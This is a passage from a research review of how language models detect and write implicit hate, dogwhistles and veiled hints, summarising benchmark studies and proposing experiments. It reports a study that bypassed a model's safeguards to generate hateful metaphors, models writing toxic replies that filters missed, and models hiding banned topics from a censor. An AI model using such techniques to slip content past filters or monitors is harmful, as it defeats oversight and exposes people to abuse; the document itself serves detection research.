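In *Sheep's Skin, Wolf's Deeds*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 150 examples each of explicit, implicit and metaphorical hate. To create the metaphorical examples, they bypassed a language model's safeguards and had it restate openly hateful sentences as metaphors. They then gave each tested model a safety policy with the text and asked whether the text violated the policy.

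Every model recognised more than 71% of the explicit examples. Accuracy fell for the implicit ones and fell again for the metaphors, both for general models and for specialised filters. The best general model on metaphors, Gemini 1.5 Pro, recognised 54.6% of them. (With 150 examples, chance alone could move that figure by about eight points either way.)

The test included no harmless metaphors, so the results don't show whether Gemini would also have flagged an innocent remark about gardening. The human check had a problem too, because the three annotators approved each metaphor while looking at the openly hateful sentence behind it. Someone who has just read "fathers can't bake" will easily find that meaning in "some hands are made for carrying plates", but someone who sees only the metaphor may not. Zeng and colleagues report no test with readers who hadn't seen the original sentences,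 so most people may also miss some of the metaphors that Gemini missed.

In another experiment, the researchers placed an openly hateful statement in a conversation. They counted it as a success if the model refused to continue or warned about the content. The table gives success rates in per cent, according to what came before the statement.

| Model | Nothing | A neutral opening line | The opening and one metaphor | The opening and two metaphors | The opening and three metaphors |
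|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 89 | 81 | 45 | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99 | 95 | 82 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 96 | 92 | 79 | 68 | 77 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90 | 68 | 65 | 38 | 32 |
| Mistral Large | 89 | 75 | 72 | 42 | 40 |

GPT-4o's rate fell by more than half. Zeng and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to the metaphors, which they argue disguise the hate that follows. That may be right, but the experiment lacks a control in which three harmless remarks come before the explicit statement. Llama 3 lost 22 of its 58 points after only a neutral opening line, so earlier conversation alone seems to make some models less likely to object.

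A low rate here doesn't mean that the model failed to recognise the hate, either. GPT-4o objected to 95% of the explicit statements when they stood alone, so it presumably still understood them three turns later. It may have read the whole exchange more charitably, or kept to the conversation's friendly tone. Zeng and colleagues note that a model's internal state may register hostility even when its reply doesn't.

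All five are 2024 models. *Harm or Humor* (2026) gives some idea of progress since then, though it uses different material. In its test on humorous videos, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro identified 73.8% of the explicitly harmful ones and 61.2% of the implicitly harmful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on implicit harm, at 66.7%, and its rates for the two kinds were almost the same. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had a slightly lower overall F1 (76.9% against 79.5%), apparently because it was sometimes more permissive with ambiguous material. These models date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

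### Explaining a code, spotting its use, and discovering it

"Detecting dogwhistles" can mean any of three tasks, and models are much better at explaining a coded phrase than at discovering one. Suppose a parents' group has started calling the fathers "the plate people". Researchers could ask a model what the phrase means, or whether "the plate people are late" refers to the fathers or to the firm that hires out the crockery. They could also give the model thousands of messages and see whether it can identify an ordinary phrase that has become a code.

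In *IYKYK*, De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) tested how well Llama 3.3 could explain in-group terms from two extremist forums, one misogynist (Incels) and one white supremacist (Stormfront). They collected 19.4 million posts from the forums, asked the model to define terms that members use, and had experts on these groups judge the definitions. Given only the term and a general description of in-group language, Llama defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly. With fuller instructions and ten posts containing the term, it defined 90.3% correctly.

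The model could therefore usually work out a coded term from seeing it in use, even if it hadn't seen it explained before. On Stormfront the figure with ten posts was lower, at 73.5%, and most of the gain came from the first post. De Kock and colleagues suspect that this is because Stormfront's members rely more on acronyms and symbols, whose meaning is seldom clear from the surrounding sentence. Examples can also mislead. For one term, all ten posts happened to use the word in its ordinary sense.

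Deciding whether a word is in-group language proved harder. Llama's best F1 was 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. The Incels score fell to 71.0% when the researchers removed words built from a few parts that forum members use constantly. Adding example posts led most models to label more words as in-group language, which raised recall and lowered precision. The human labels were fairly reliable, as agreement between the experts and one of the researchers reached κ values of 0.76 and 0.79 in a trial round. In-group language isn't necessarily hateful, since members also use it to talk about films and exercise.

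*Silent Signals*, Kruk and colleagues' study of coded and ordinary uses of the same word, compares models with 62 crowdworkers on 100 sentences, half of which contain a dogwhistle. The table gives their accuracy on each task in per cent.

| Task | Crowdworkers | GPT-4, no examples | Gemini, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a dogwhistle is present | 66.8 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| Identify it | 49.0 | 59.8 | 75.5 |
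| Define it | 47.3 | 54.6 | 73.5 |

The crowdworkers chose terms and definitions from a short list, which should have made the task easier. Even so, they did about as well at identifying dogwhistles as someone who always answered "there isn't one". This result is expected if dogwhistles work, since most people are outside the in-group. The models may have had an advantage that has little to do with inference, because the dogwhistles came from a public glossary that could have been in their training data.

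Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier by giving GPT-4 a term, its coded meaning and ten sentences containing it, and asking which sentences used the coded meaning. They repeated the question and kept only the answers that stayed the same. In a small test with 13 terms, up to 96.2% of the uses that GPT-4 marked as coded were in fact coded. They applied the method to about 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congress, which yielded 16,550 coded examples.

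In a manual check of 400 of these examples, 85.3% were correct, or 89.4% if words with a coded meaning missing from the glossary are included. Most of the remaining errors were passages that referred to a code without endorsing it, such as a politician's warning about hostility to Muslims. The method also discarded many genuine cases to increase precision, so it works well for collecting examples but poorly for estimating how common dogwhistles are.

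None of this helps detect coded terms that nobody has identified yet. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) gave several systems a fifth of the known dogwhistles in a body of posts and had them look for the rest. Their own system finds posts that resemble those containing the known terms. Then either a language model lists suspicious phrases in those posts, or a filter selects the posts likely to contain dogwhistles and a second program extracts the keywords.

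Sasse and colleagues score the results with F0.5, a relative of F1 that gives precision more weight, because a person has to check every suggestion:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The table shows the best result for each source, in per cent.

| Source of the posts | Precision | Share of dogwhistles found | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, a dogwhistle in every post | 20.3 | 56.3 | 23.3 |
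| Gab, a network popular with the far right | 14.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Twitter, mostly posts without one | 10.0 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

On Twitter posts, a version that asked a small Llama model to list dogwhistles found 60% of them, but fewer than one in a hundred of its suggestions were correct. The test was also easier than real use would be, because one post in seven contained a term from the glossary, which must be a far higher share than on Twitter as a whole.

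The scoring would also have penalised a system for discovering a real dogwhistle missing from the glossary, by lowering its precision. Sasse and colleagues used only small open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. But the systems tended to return old, well-known terms and miss recent ones, which is a serious weakness in a method for discovering new codes.

### Supplying the missing background

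Brook and Markov tested whether a model could supply the background knowledge needed to understand a hint. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write a short note for each tweet in Latent Hatred, covering the people and events mentioned and any implied meaning. The instructions didn't mention hate speech. They then gave a small classifier the tweet and the note together.

The notes raised macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless tweets, from 0.72 to 0.75. This was the best result from four ways of combining the two texts. Rewriting the tweet to include the background lowered the score to 0.71.

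The net gain from the notes was modest, but many individual classifications changed in both directions. With the notes, the classifier missed 158 hateful tweets that it had caught without them, often because a long, neutral explanation diluted a short, openly hateful message. It also wrongly flagged 187 harmless tweets that it had previously passed. One of these warned readers against joining an extremist movement, and the note about the movement apparently made the warning look hateful.

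Real context may help more than generated context. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,120 implicitly misogynistic Italian comments posted on Facebook under news articles. With English instructions, the model recognised 77.1% of them from the comment alone and 89.1% when also given the headline. With Italian instructions, adding the headline raised recognition only from 83.8% to 86.5%.

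Crescenzi and colleagues then added passages from Wikipedia, slang dictionaries or two feminist books. The books raised recall on the Italian comments to as much as 92.3%, but lowered it on an English collection from 96.6% to 72.3%. The English texts were often blunt jokes or contained slurs, so the added passages may have been a distraction. Neither collection contained harmless texts, so the experiment did not measure false alarms.

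In a more revealing check, two of the researchers rated how well the model's explanations captured the implied insult, from 0 to 2. In a sample of 100 Italian comments, explanations written with only the headline as context averaged 0.59. Adding passages from the feminist books raised the average to 0.93, still less than half the maximum. The sample favoured comments for which the system had found a lot of material, so it may not be typical. But the model flagged nine comments in ten and explained few of them properly, so in many cases it was probably reacting to the topic or tone, and a correct flag is weak evidence that it understood the implied insult.

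Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, did include harmless texts. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 600 statements from ToxiGen, which Hartvigsen and colleagues built with GPT-3. With ordinary prompts, the model caught between 42% and 59% of the hateful statements. In the new system, a moderating model could query a second model when it was uncertain, and the second model had Wikipedia material about the group in question. This system caught 75% of the hateful statements, and the reported averages imply false alarms on only about 3% of the harmless ones. This is the most convincing of the three results, though 600 statements generated by one model are a narrow test.

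### Shallow, targeted and context-dependent cases

Wang and colleagues argue that background information helps with some hints more than others because hints leave out different things. They divide comments into three kinds. A shallow comment, such as "Fathers buy their cakes", has a meaning that readers can get from the wording. A targeted comment points to a particular person, place or event. "Shall we book the fire brigade again?" reads as an insult only to people who remember whose cake set off the smoke alarm last year. A context-dependent comment, such as "Another triumph from the dads", could be sincere or sarcastic, and the reader has to work out the situation to tell which.

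Their system first sorts comments into shallow, targeted and context-dependent ones. A small language model judges the shallow comments on its own. For targeted comments, a large model writes an explanation, which a small model then reads. Context-dependent comments go to a large model with a written guide to inferring the situation. Other copies of that model have revised the guide after earlier mistakes.

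The table gives accuracy in per cent on two English and two Chinese collections. Where there are two figures, the first is for the small model alone and the second for the specialised method. LHd apparently refers to Latent Hatred.

| Collection | Shallow | Targeted | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC (English) | 81.6 | 66.6 → 84.5 | 66.2 → 80.9 |
| LHd (English) | 63.7 | 60.4 → 81.2 | 60.4 → 68.1 |
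| State_ToxiCN (Chinese) | 79.5 | 69.9 → 74.9 | 60.7 → 69.5 |
| ProsCons (Chinese) | 89.8 | 87.7 → 93.4 | 85.6 → 91.0 |

The small model did best on shallow comments in all four collections, which supports the idea that the other kinds require something extra. Context-dependent comments remained harder than targeted ones even with the specialised methods. This makes sense because a model can look up or recall an event but can only guess at a situation nobody has described.

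The small model still misclassifies some shallow comments. Using the large model and its guide on them raised accuracy by between 4 and 7 points in three collections. Wang and colleagues keep the small model for these comments mainly because it takes a few hundredths of a second per comment, while the large one takes seconds.

Overall, the system scored 69.6% on LHd, compared with 64.5% for GPT-4 alone. Perfect sorting, using the human annotators' categories, would have raised the system's score only to 70.1%, so most of the remaining errors come from judging the comments rather than sorting them. The figures for targeted comments may be optimistic because the method trains on the test comments (without their labels). A moderation service would have to repeat that training as new comments arrived.

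### When harmful texts are rare

These collections contain far more hate than most places where people write. Zeng and colleagues cite a count across seven collections that researchers had assembled to study hate. Even in these, implicit hate that used a rhetorical device made up only 0.9% of the texts.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 messages are harmful, and a detector has 70% recall and false alarms on 5% of harmless messages. It catches 70 of the 100 harmful messages. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Of the 565 flagged messages, only 70 are harmful, or about 12%. In general, if b is the share of harmful texts, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

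precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The same detector looks very different as b changes:

| Share of texts that are harmful | Share of flagged texts that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% |

A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts would make this detector look excellent. But if a moderator used it where 1% of messages are harmful, about seven of every eight flagged messages would be harmless. A service that removed flagged messages automatically would delete those too, and some groups may bear more of these errors, since detectors are prone to flag harmless mentions of minorities.

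Raising recall barely improves precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful. Even if the detector caught every harmful message, precision would be only 17%. To reach 50% at the original 70% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.7%. With the 75% recall and roughly 3% false-alarm rate of the system that Gajewska and colleagues built, precision would rise to about 20%.

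There is good reason to test detectors on harmful and harmless posts in the proportions in which they really occur. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tests OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Perspective API and widely used open classifiers this way in several languages. Results from a balanced collection can show which of two detectors is better at telling implicit harm from harmless remarks, but not whether either is fit to delete posts without supervision.

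### Tests that announce the possibility of hate

Most of the tests above include instructions on what to look for. Zeng and colleagues attach a safety policy to the text, Kruk and colleagues define dogwhistles, and De Kock and colleagues ask for the in-group meaning of a word. In ordinary chatbot use, a veiled insult appears as part of another task. A parent might paste in the message about the paper plates and ask for a friendlier version or a Polish translation, without suggesting that anything is wrong with it.

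Telling a model that a text may be hateful changes the task in at least two ways. It indicates which of several readings matters, so the model no longer has to work out much of this for itself. It can also push the model towards answering yes when the text is unclear. If every text in the test is hateful, as in the metaphor and misogyny experiments, a model that labels everything hateful scores as well as one that recognises the implicit meaning. Adding harmless texts separates the two, but the model has still been told what to look for.

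A high score on an announced test therefore shows at most that a model can find the harmful reading when asked to look for it, not how often it would do so while translating. The conversation experiment by Zeng and colleagues is closer to ordinary use, as nobody asked the models to judge anything. But it may undercount recognition, because a chatbot may notice an insult and say nothing. Likewise, a model that translates a rude message politely may have noticed the rudeness, since a polite translation is often what the user needs.

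A better experiment would give a model pairs of texts that differ only in whether a phrase is coded, and ask it, for example, to summarise them or explain them to a newcomer. Researchers could then count how often the model mentions a real hidden meaning and how often it invents one. The background notes from Brook and Markov would be suitable material, because the instructions asked about implied meanings without mentioning hate. The two researchers measured only whether the notes helped the classifier, but they suggest evaluating the notes themselves as future work.

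After such a task, the researchers could also ask the model directly whether the text was insulting. If the model had summarised the message about the plates without comment and then explained the insult correctly, it would clearly have the knowledge needed to recognise the insult. The researchers still wouldn't know whether it had noticed the insult while summarising, because the question may have prompted the inference.

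## Whether a model that can write a hidden meaning can also read it

In the cake sale example, the parent who wrote the remark about paper plates and the readers who see the insult in it rely on the same background knowledge. If a language model learns such knowledge once and uses it for both writing and reading, a model that gets better at writing hints should also get better at recognising them. That would be reassuring, because detectors would then improve more or less automatically as writers did.

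Grice's theory gives a further reason to expect a link between writing hidden meanings and reading them. Speakers who imply something count on hearers to work it out, so on this view, hinting well requires predicting how they will interpret the remark.

But the two roles start from different information. The writer already has the message and needs only one sentence that conveys it. The reader has only the sentence, and must weigh the insult against innocent explanations, such as that everybody else has already signed up to bake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of messages about the sale are digs at the fathers, that one dig in ten is the remark about plates, and that one innocent message in a hundred is the same remark. Then

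P(dig | remark) = (0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.17

A dig is ten times as likely as an innocent message to take this form, but the remark is still innocent about five times in six because innocent messages are much more common. The writer starts with the intended meaning and so never has to work out these odds.

The reader also has an advantage, since it only has to judge a sentence yes or no, while the writer has to find the words. So the asymmetry doesn't establish which role is harder for a model, but it does show how a model could be good at one and poor at the other. A model might also write hints without predicting how any reader would interpret them, by imitating the veiled insults in its training data.

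### Creating, choosing and checking

Researchers have compared what models can produce with what they can judge on many ordinary tasks, with results that seem to conflict.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) is the best-known statement that models create better than they understand. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 thirteen language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue or summarising an article. For each task, the models wrote an answer in one version and had to pick the right answer from a list in the other. On ten of the thirteen, at least one of the models did better than people at writing answers but worse at picking them. GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the wrong ones were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

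The hypothesis is about models compared with people. Let g measure how well someone generates answers to a task and u how well they understand it. The claim is that

g(human) = g(model) implies u(human) − u(model) > ε

where ε is some sizeable margin. In words, a person who writes as well as the model should understand more than the model does. A model can fit this description and still be better at picking answers than at writing them. Something like this happened with pictures: the programs that matched images to descriptions did worse than people, but they were still more accurate than the program that drew the images.

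Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, tested whether a model's answers are consistent with its later judgements of them. In their opening example, ChatGPT answers "15" to "what is 7+8?" and then calls "7+8=15" false. A model that approved every answer would score 100%, so on some tasks they asked at random for a correct or an incorrect answer, and on others they shuffled the order of the options. With these controls, guessing gives a consistency of 50%. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 60%.

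One of their tasks concerned harm. The model wrote either an innocuous or a harmful reply to a harmful question, and then judged whether the reply was harmful. Alpaca's consistency was 51.6%, barely above guessing. This doesn't reveal which role failed, because Alpaca may have written a harmless reply when asked for a harmful one, or may have misjudged a reply that was just as requested. (The earlier test in which GPT-3.5-turbo, told to look for implied toxicity, missed almost a third of its own veiled replies is more informative, since people had judged those replies toxic.)

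By contrast, the more recent *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that on very hard questions, models' ability to check answers grew faster than their ability to give them. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of a sample of expert-written questions correctly, but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy.

That 65% overstates the checker's ability, because most answers to such questions are wrong and a checker that rejected everything would score very well. In a larger comparison of checking methods, the published figures imply that only about 13% of the answers were right. Rejecting all of them would have been 87% accurate, better than any method tested. A fairer score averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Any checker that ignores the answers gets 50% on this score. The table gives both shares in per cent, calculated from the published results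 for a simple instruction to judge correctness.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91 | 11 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 97 | 13 | 55 |
| o3 | 78 | 55 | 67 |

The two weaker checkers approved nearly everything, and only o3 showed much ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Checking therefore improved with stronger models, though from a very low level. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3 but was worse at checking, so skill at answering didn't closely predict skill at checking. Nie and colleagues also found that models overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same company. They tested only correctness, but if a similar bias applied to tone, a model would be an especially poor judge of its own hints.

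The studies seem to conflict largely because they make different comparisons. *The Generative AI Paradox* compares a model with people, while Nie and colleagues compare a model's checking with its own answering, so both can be right about the same model. Results also depend on the wrong options offered, as the two GPT-4 results on summaries show. Raw percentages for checking and answering aren't comparable, because guessing scores about 50% on yes-or-no questions but close to zero when the model has to write the answer.

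### Confirming a fact before being able to supply it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, argue that researchers have also been using one name for several gaps. There is a factual gap between recognising a name and recalling it, a computational gap between checking a solution and finding one, and an aesthetic gap between preferring the better of two stories and being able to write it. Reading a hint may involve all three, since it can require knowing a code, drawing an inference from the situation and judging tone.

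Their experiments concern the factual gap. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them after each pass through the training sentences. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could supply it. For a while, a model could answer "Is this the cure?" well above chance but could almost never answer "What is the cure?". After further training on unrelated facts, the ability to supply the answer collapsed, while the ability to confirm it faded more slowly.

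The researchers then changed the facts. The models learned to give the new answer but went on confirming the old one. Coded terms change in much the same way, so a model might still confirm a coded sense long after the in-group has abandoned it. This is a guess, because the experiments did not include coded terms.

When a test question mentions the possible harm, it supplies much of the remark's hidden meaning, so the task resembles confirming a fact. A model that translates or summarises a remark has to work out the meaning itself, which is closer to generating an answer. If models are better at checking answers than generating them, that advantage may not carry over to ordinary use.

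### Training the two roles to agree

A model's writing and its judgement can disagree for an innocent reason. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for the same event, but a model will seldom write the second because people seldom use it. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this by comparing how probable an answer is when someone asks for a right answer with how probable it is when someone asks for a wrong one:

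adjusted score = log p(answer | right answer requested) − log p(answer | wrong answer requested)

A common phrase has a fairly high probability in both cases, so its commonness largely cancels out. The researchers derive the correction from a model of an ideal speaker who never gives an answer they believe is wrong.

The same reasoning probably applies to hints. There are many roundabout ways to call someone a bad cook, and each is rarer than the plain way. A model could understand them all and rarely write any, so what it writes by default may be weak evidence of what it can read.

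Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models so that their adjusted writing scores ranked answers in the same order as their own judgements. On tasks such as writing code and following detailed instructions, the correlation between the two was up to 27 points higher than with the next-best method, and the judgements did not get worse. The researchers don't show that the models gave better answers after this training.

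*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method, works in the other direction by training a model's judgements to follow its writing. This raised the correlation between the two by about 32 points on average. But closer agreement is of little use if the model gets worse at either role, as happened with a small Gemma model on a synonym task. The correlation rose from 58% to 77%, while the correct synonyms fell from near the top of the model's list of likely words to thousands of places down.

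Li and colleagues had more success by keeping only the cases in which a model's answer and its judgement agreed, then training the model further on those. Alpaca's consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and both its answers and its judgements improved. This is the best sign so far that answering and judging can help each other. However, the training included examples of both, so the result can't show that training on one improves the other.

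### The same model as speaker and listener

All of this work concerns right and wrong answers. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) comes closer to implied meaning, with tasks that depend partly on what speakers and listeners take for granted. One task uses questions that contain a false assumption, such as "How old is the current king of France?", where a good reply corrects the assumption. Another tests the choice between small words. For example, "a sun" is odd because it suggests that there are several, so a careful speaker writes "the sun". The third is a set of logic puzzles. Each model acted as both speaker and listener on the same items.

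The task with small words allows the fairest comparison, because both roles involved a choice between two options. Ten of the fourteen models did better as listeners. Mistral-7B, for example, judged 96% of the sentences correctly but chose the right word only 60% of the time. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the strongest models in the experiment, did the reverse. They always chose the right word but judged only 86% and 82% of the sentences correctly.

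Sieker and Zarrieß also checked whether judging an item correctly predicted choosing the right word for it. For most models it did not, and several did worse on the items they had judged correctly. GPT-4o seems to show a strong link on the false assumptions. In one set of questions, it replied well to 61% of the items it judged correctly and to 5% of the others. But if it was judging its own earlier replies, as the item-by-item comparison suggests, it would produce the same pattern by nearly always answering "this reply rejects the assumption", because that answer is right when the reply is good and wrong when it is bad.

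People usually understand more than they can say. Sieker and Zarrieß cite a study of more than 100,000 young children in which comprehension typically developed earlier and further than production. In *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that some models, more often the larger ones, show human-like differences between producing and interpreting pronouns, though the result also depended on the wording of the instructions.

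### Listing, explaining and spotting dogwhistles

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested roughly both roles, writing and reading, on harmful meanings. They compiled a glossary of 340 dogwhistles and asked GPT-3 to list examples. Over many requests, it produced 153 of the 340, or 45%. About a third of its frequent suggestions weren't dogwhistles, and one common mistake was to state a prejudice openly instead of in code.

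They also asked GPT-3 what each term meant. With a plain question, it gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers. Adding the word "secretly" raised this to 30%, adding a definition of dogwhistles raised it to 44%, and adding both raised it to 54%. For four in five terms, at least one of the twelve versions of the question produced the hidden meaning, so GPT-3 had much more of the relevant knowledge than a plain question revealed.

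GPT-3 was better in both roles with the language of political speeches than with internet slang.

| Kind of dogwhistle | Share that GPT-3 listed | Answers that gave the hidden meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, as in political speeches | 69.4% | 56.0% |
| Informal, mostly from the internet | 12.9% | 29.4% |

Transphobic terms were also among the hardest for GPT-3 both to list and to explain. This is some evidence of a link between the two abilities, but the most likely reason is exposure during training. The political terms probably appeared often in its training data, including in articles that explain them, and such articles would help with both tasks. Listing a code is also much easier than using one in a message that the intended readers will understand.

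Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify the dogwhistle in five real texts. It got two completely right. In the other three, it found something relevant but picked out the wrong words or gave the wrong explanation. The sample was very small, and because every text contained a dogwhistle, the test couldn't reveal false alarms. Kruk and colleagues later extended this work with a test of 100 sentences, half of them innocent. Again, models often detected that a sentence was coded but picked out some other provocative phrase as the dogwhistle. At the end of 2024, Sasse and colleagues counted only these two studies of detecting English dogwhistles.

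### Hints for some readers and not others

The most demanding tests of subtlety use harmless material. Ahuja and colleagues count a hint as successful only if the intended readers, and nobody else, understand it. So in their picture game, a clue scores if some but not all of the other three players find the right card. GPT-5's clue to a picture of a many-headed dragon was "Too many heads of department", a pun that makes the right card obvious.

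| Model | Clues that only some players solved (%) | Clues that everyone solved (%) | Points won by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.9 | 52.3 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6 | 59.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.3 | 71.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5 | 24.3 | 74.7 | 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.1 | 72.4 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.8 | 74.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.5 | 75.6 | 5.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest total score in the game, but everyone solved its clue 59% of the time. The rank correlation between writing good clues and guessing (the first and last columns of figures) is about −0.3. With only seven models, this is no evidence of a relationship in either direction.

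Neither column measures quite what it should. If each of the three players finds the card with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that some but not all of them find it is

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³

This is 75% when p is one half. If everyone guessed blindly among the other players' cards, it would still be 67%. Vague clues would therefore score higher than every model in the table, and Gemma's lead may come partly from loose descriptions, as it also gave the most clues that nobody solved. The guessing points are similarly flawed because most of the clues were obvious, so the points mainly reward matching a plain description to a picture.

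A variant with shared background is a better test because the writer has a particular reader. Two copies of one model received the same stories, knew they shared them, and played against two players who had not seen them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of obvious clues fell by 30% to 50%. Gemini, for example, pointed to a picture of a turkey by alluding to a story about a Thanksgiving dinner. Even so, the models scored only about half the maximum. They often alluded to a story but also described the picture so clearly that players could identify it without knowing the story.

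In a further round, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 the same stories without telling them that the stories were shared. GPT-5 used the stories in 20% of its clues, down from 93%, and its score for clues fell from 4.8 to 1.2. Gemini still used them in 83% of its clues and did no worse than before, yet it almost never mentioned in its written reasoning that another player might know the stories. If that reasoning is a fair record, Gemini wrote hints that suited a particular reader without working out that such a reader existed, which weakens the idea that skilful hinting requires predicting how someone will read the hint.

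To test reading, the researchers had models write allegories of 27 historical events and asked six models what each story was about. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 26% of the events when told to read as a literary critic, and 73% when told to read as a historian and given a name for the reader. The historian instruction by itself raised the figure to 63%. The name added the other ten points, but it was also a clue, because the researchers chose names to suit the event, such as an Indian name for an event in Indian history. GPT-5 rose from 62% as a critic to 93% as a historian. Both models could evidently find many more of the allusions than they mentioned when reading as critics, much as GPT-3 could explain more dogwhistles when the question contained the word "secretly".

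In the hardest task, a model writes stories under censorship. An attempt succeeds if a critic recognises a banned topic, such as democracy, but an inquisitor sees only praise for the ruler. Gemini 2.5 Pro plays both readers, which differ only in the information they have about the author. GPT-5 did best, averaging 2.2 successes in up to ten attempts, but it had none when the inquisitor started with a file calling the author disloyal. An author who wrote only sincere praise had 0.4 successes, because the critic sometimes mistook it for dissent. GPT-5's successes also came from dull official manuals that the critic read as parody, so they may partly reflect the critic's imagination.

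Ahuja and colleagues had no human players for comparison, and stronger models have appeared since.

### Fooling a filter and choosing a reader

In 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote toxic replies that two commercial filters missed 97% of the time, yet models from 2025 can't keep a clue from the other players. These results don't conflict, because evading a filter is very different from hiding a clue from a player.

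A veiled insult can be obvious to every human reader as long as the filter misses it, and avoiding offensive words is often enough to get past the filter. In the games, two readers are about equally capable, but one must understand and the other must not. They differ only in some piece of knowledge, so the writer has to find wording that is clear to a reader who has it and unclear to one who doesn't.

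This explanation implies that obvious hints should stop working as filters get closer to understanding what people understand. Wen and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this. The best of the five classifiers they compared, itself a large language model, missed 58.5% of GPT-3.5-turbo's toxic replies, far fewer than the commercial filters missed. In the separate test of GPT-3.5-turbo on its own replies, it missed only about a third, but unlike the classifier, it had instructions to look for hints. To get past a detector that understood everything an ordinary reader does, a writer would need a real code, and the games suggest that the models of 2025 were poor at writing codes that only the intended reader would understand. A person could, however, supply the code and leave only the wording to the model.

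### An experiment that would settle the question

A convincing experiment would change a model's ability to write hidden meanings and measure whether its ability to read them also changes, or the reverse. Comparing more models won't show whether one ability leads to the other, because larger and newer models tend to improve at nearly everything.

A test could adapt Davidson and colleagues' use of invented facts by inventing conventions instead. Suppose that in an imaginary village, offering a guest the blue cup means that the guest talks too much. No model has seen this convention before, so none starts with an advantage. Each model reads the same description of village life, then writes messages with a hidden meaning that villagers should understand and outsiders should not. People who have learned the convention and people who haven't judge the messages. Each model also summarises messages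 by other writers, half of which mention the blue cup without any hidden meaning. The researchers count the insults each model misses and the ones it reports where there are none.

The researchers would then train one copy of each model to recognise such hints, give another copy the same amount of unrelated training, and test both on a village with different customs. If the first copy also became better than the second at writing hints, the two abilities would be linked. If it improved only at reading them, the abilities would be largely separate, and a company could not judge what its model can write from how well it detects hints.

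The reverse experiment would train a model to write hidden meanings and then test how well it reads them. This would test more directly whether detectors will keep up with writers, but it would require training a model to hide meanings from some of its readers, which Ahuja and colleagues advise against.

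## Using knowledge of harm to check and steer a chatbot's output

Even if writing hidden meanings and reading them are separate abilities, developers can use any knowledge of harm a model has to make its output safer. The model can review its own text, a second model trained on toxic text can identify words to avoid, or a program can read or change the model's internal numerical values as it writes. There is good evidence that these methods reduce open abuse, but the evidence on implicit harm is much weaker, mainly because most researchers measured success with toxicity classifiers.

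### A model that diagnoses its own text

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested whether a model can recognise harmful text without any training for the task. They showed it a sentence, asked whether the sentence contained, say, a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

p(threat | text) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

For each of six kinds of harm, the researchers tested whether models could tell harmful sentences from harmless ones, using 20,000 sentences generated by GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. The largest was right 72.7% of the time, and the largest version of T5, a Google model, 87.3%. However, the "right" answers came from Perspective API, and the researchers used only the sentences it scored highest and lowest. A veiled insult with a low score counted as harmless,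 so a model that recognised it would have been marked wrong.

The researchers then used this knowledge during writing, which they call self-debiasing. The model predicts the next word twice, once from the text so far and once from the same text after an announcement that it contains, for example, hateful language. Words that become more likely after the announcement are probably the hateful ones. For each word w,

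Δ(w) = p(w | text) − p(w | announcement + text)

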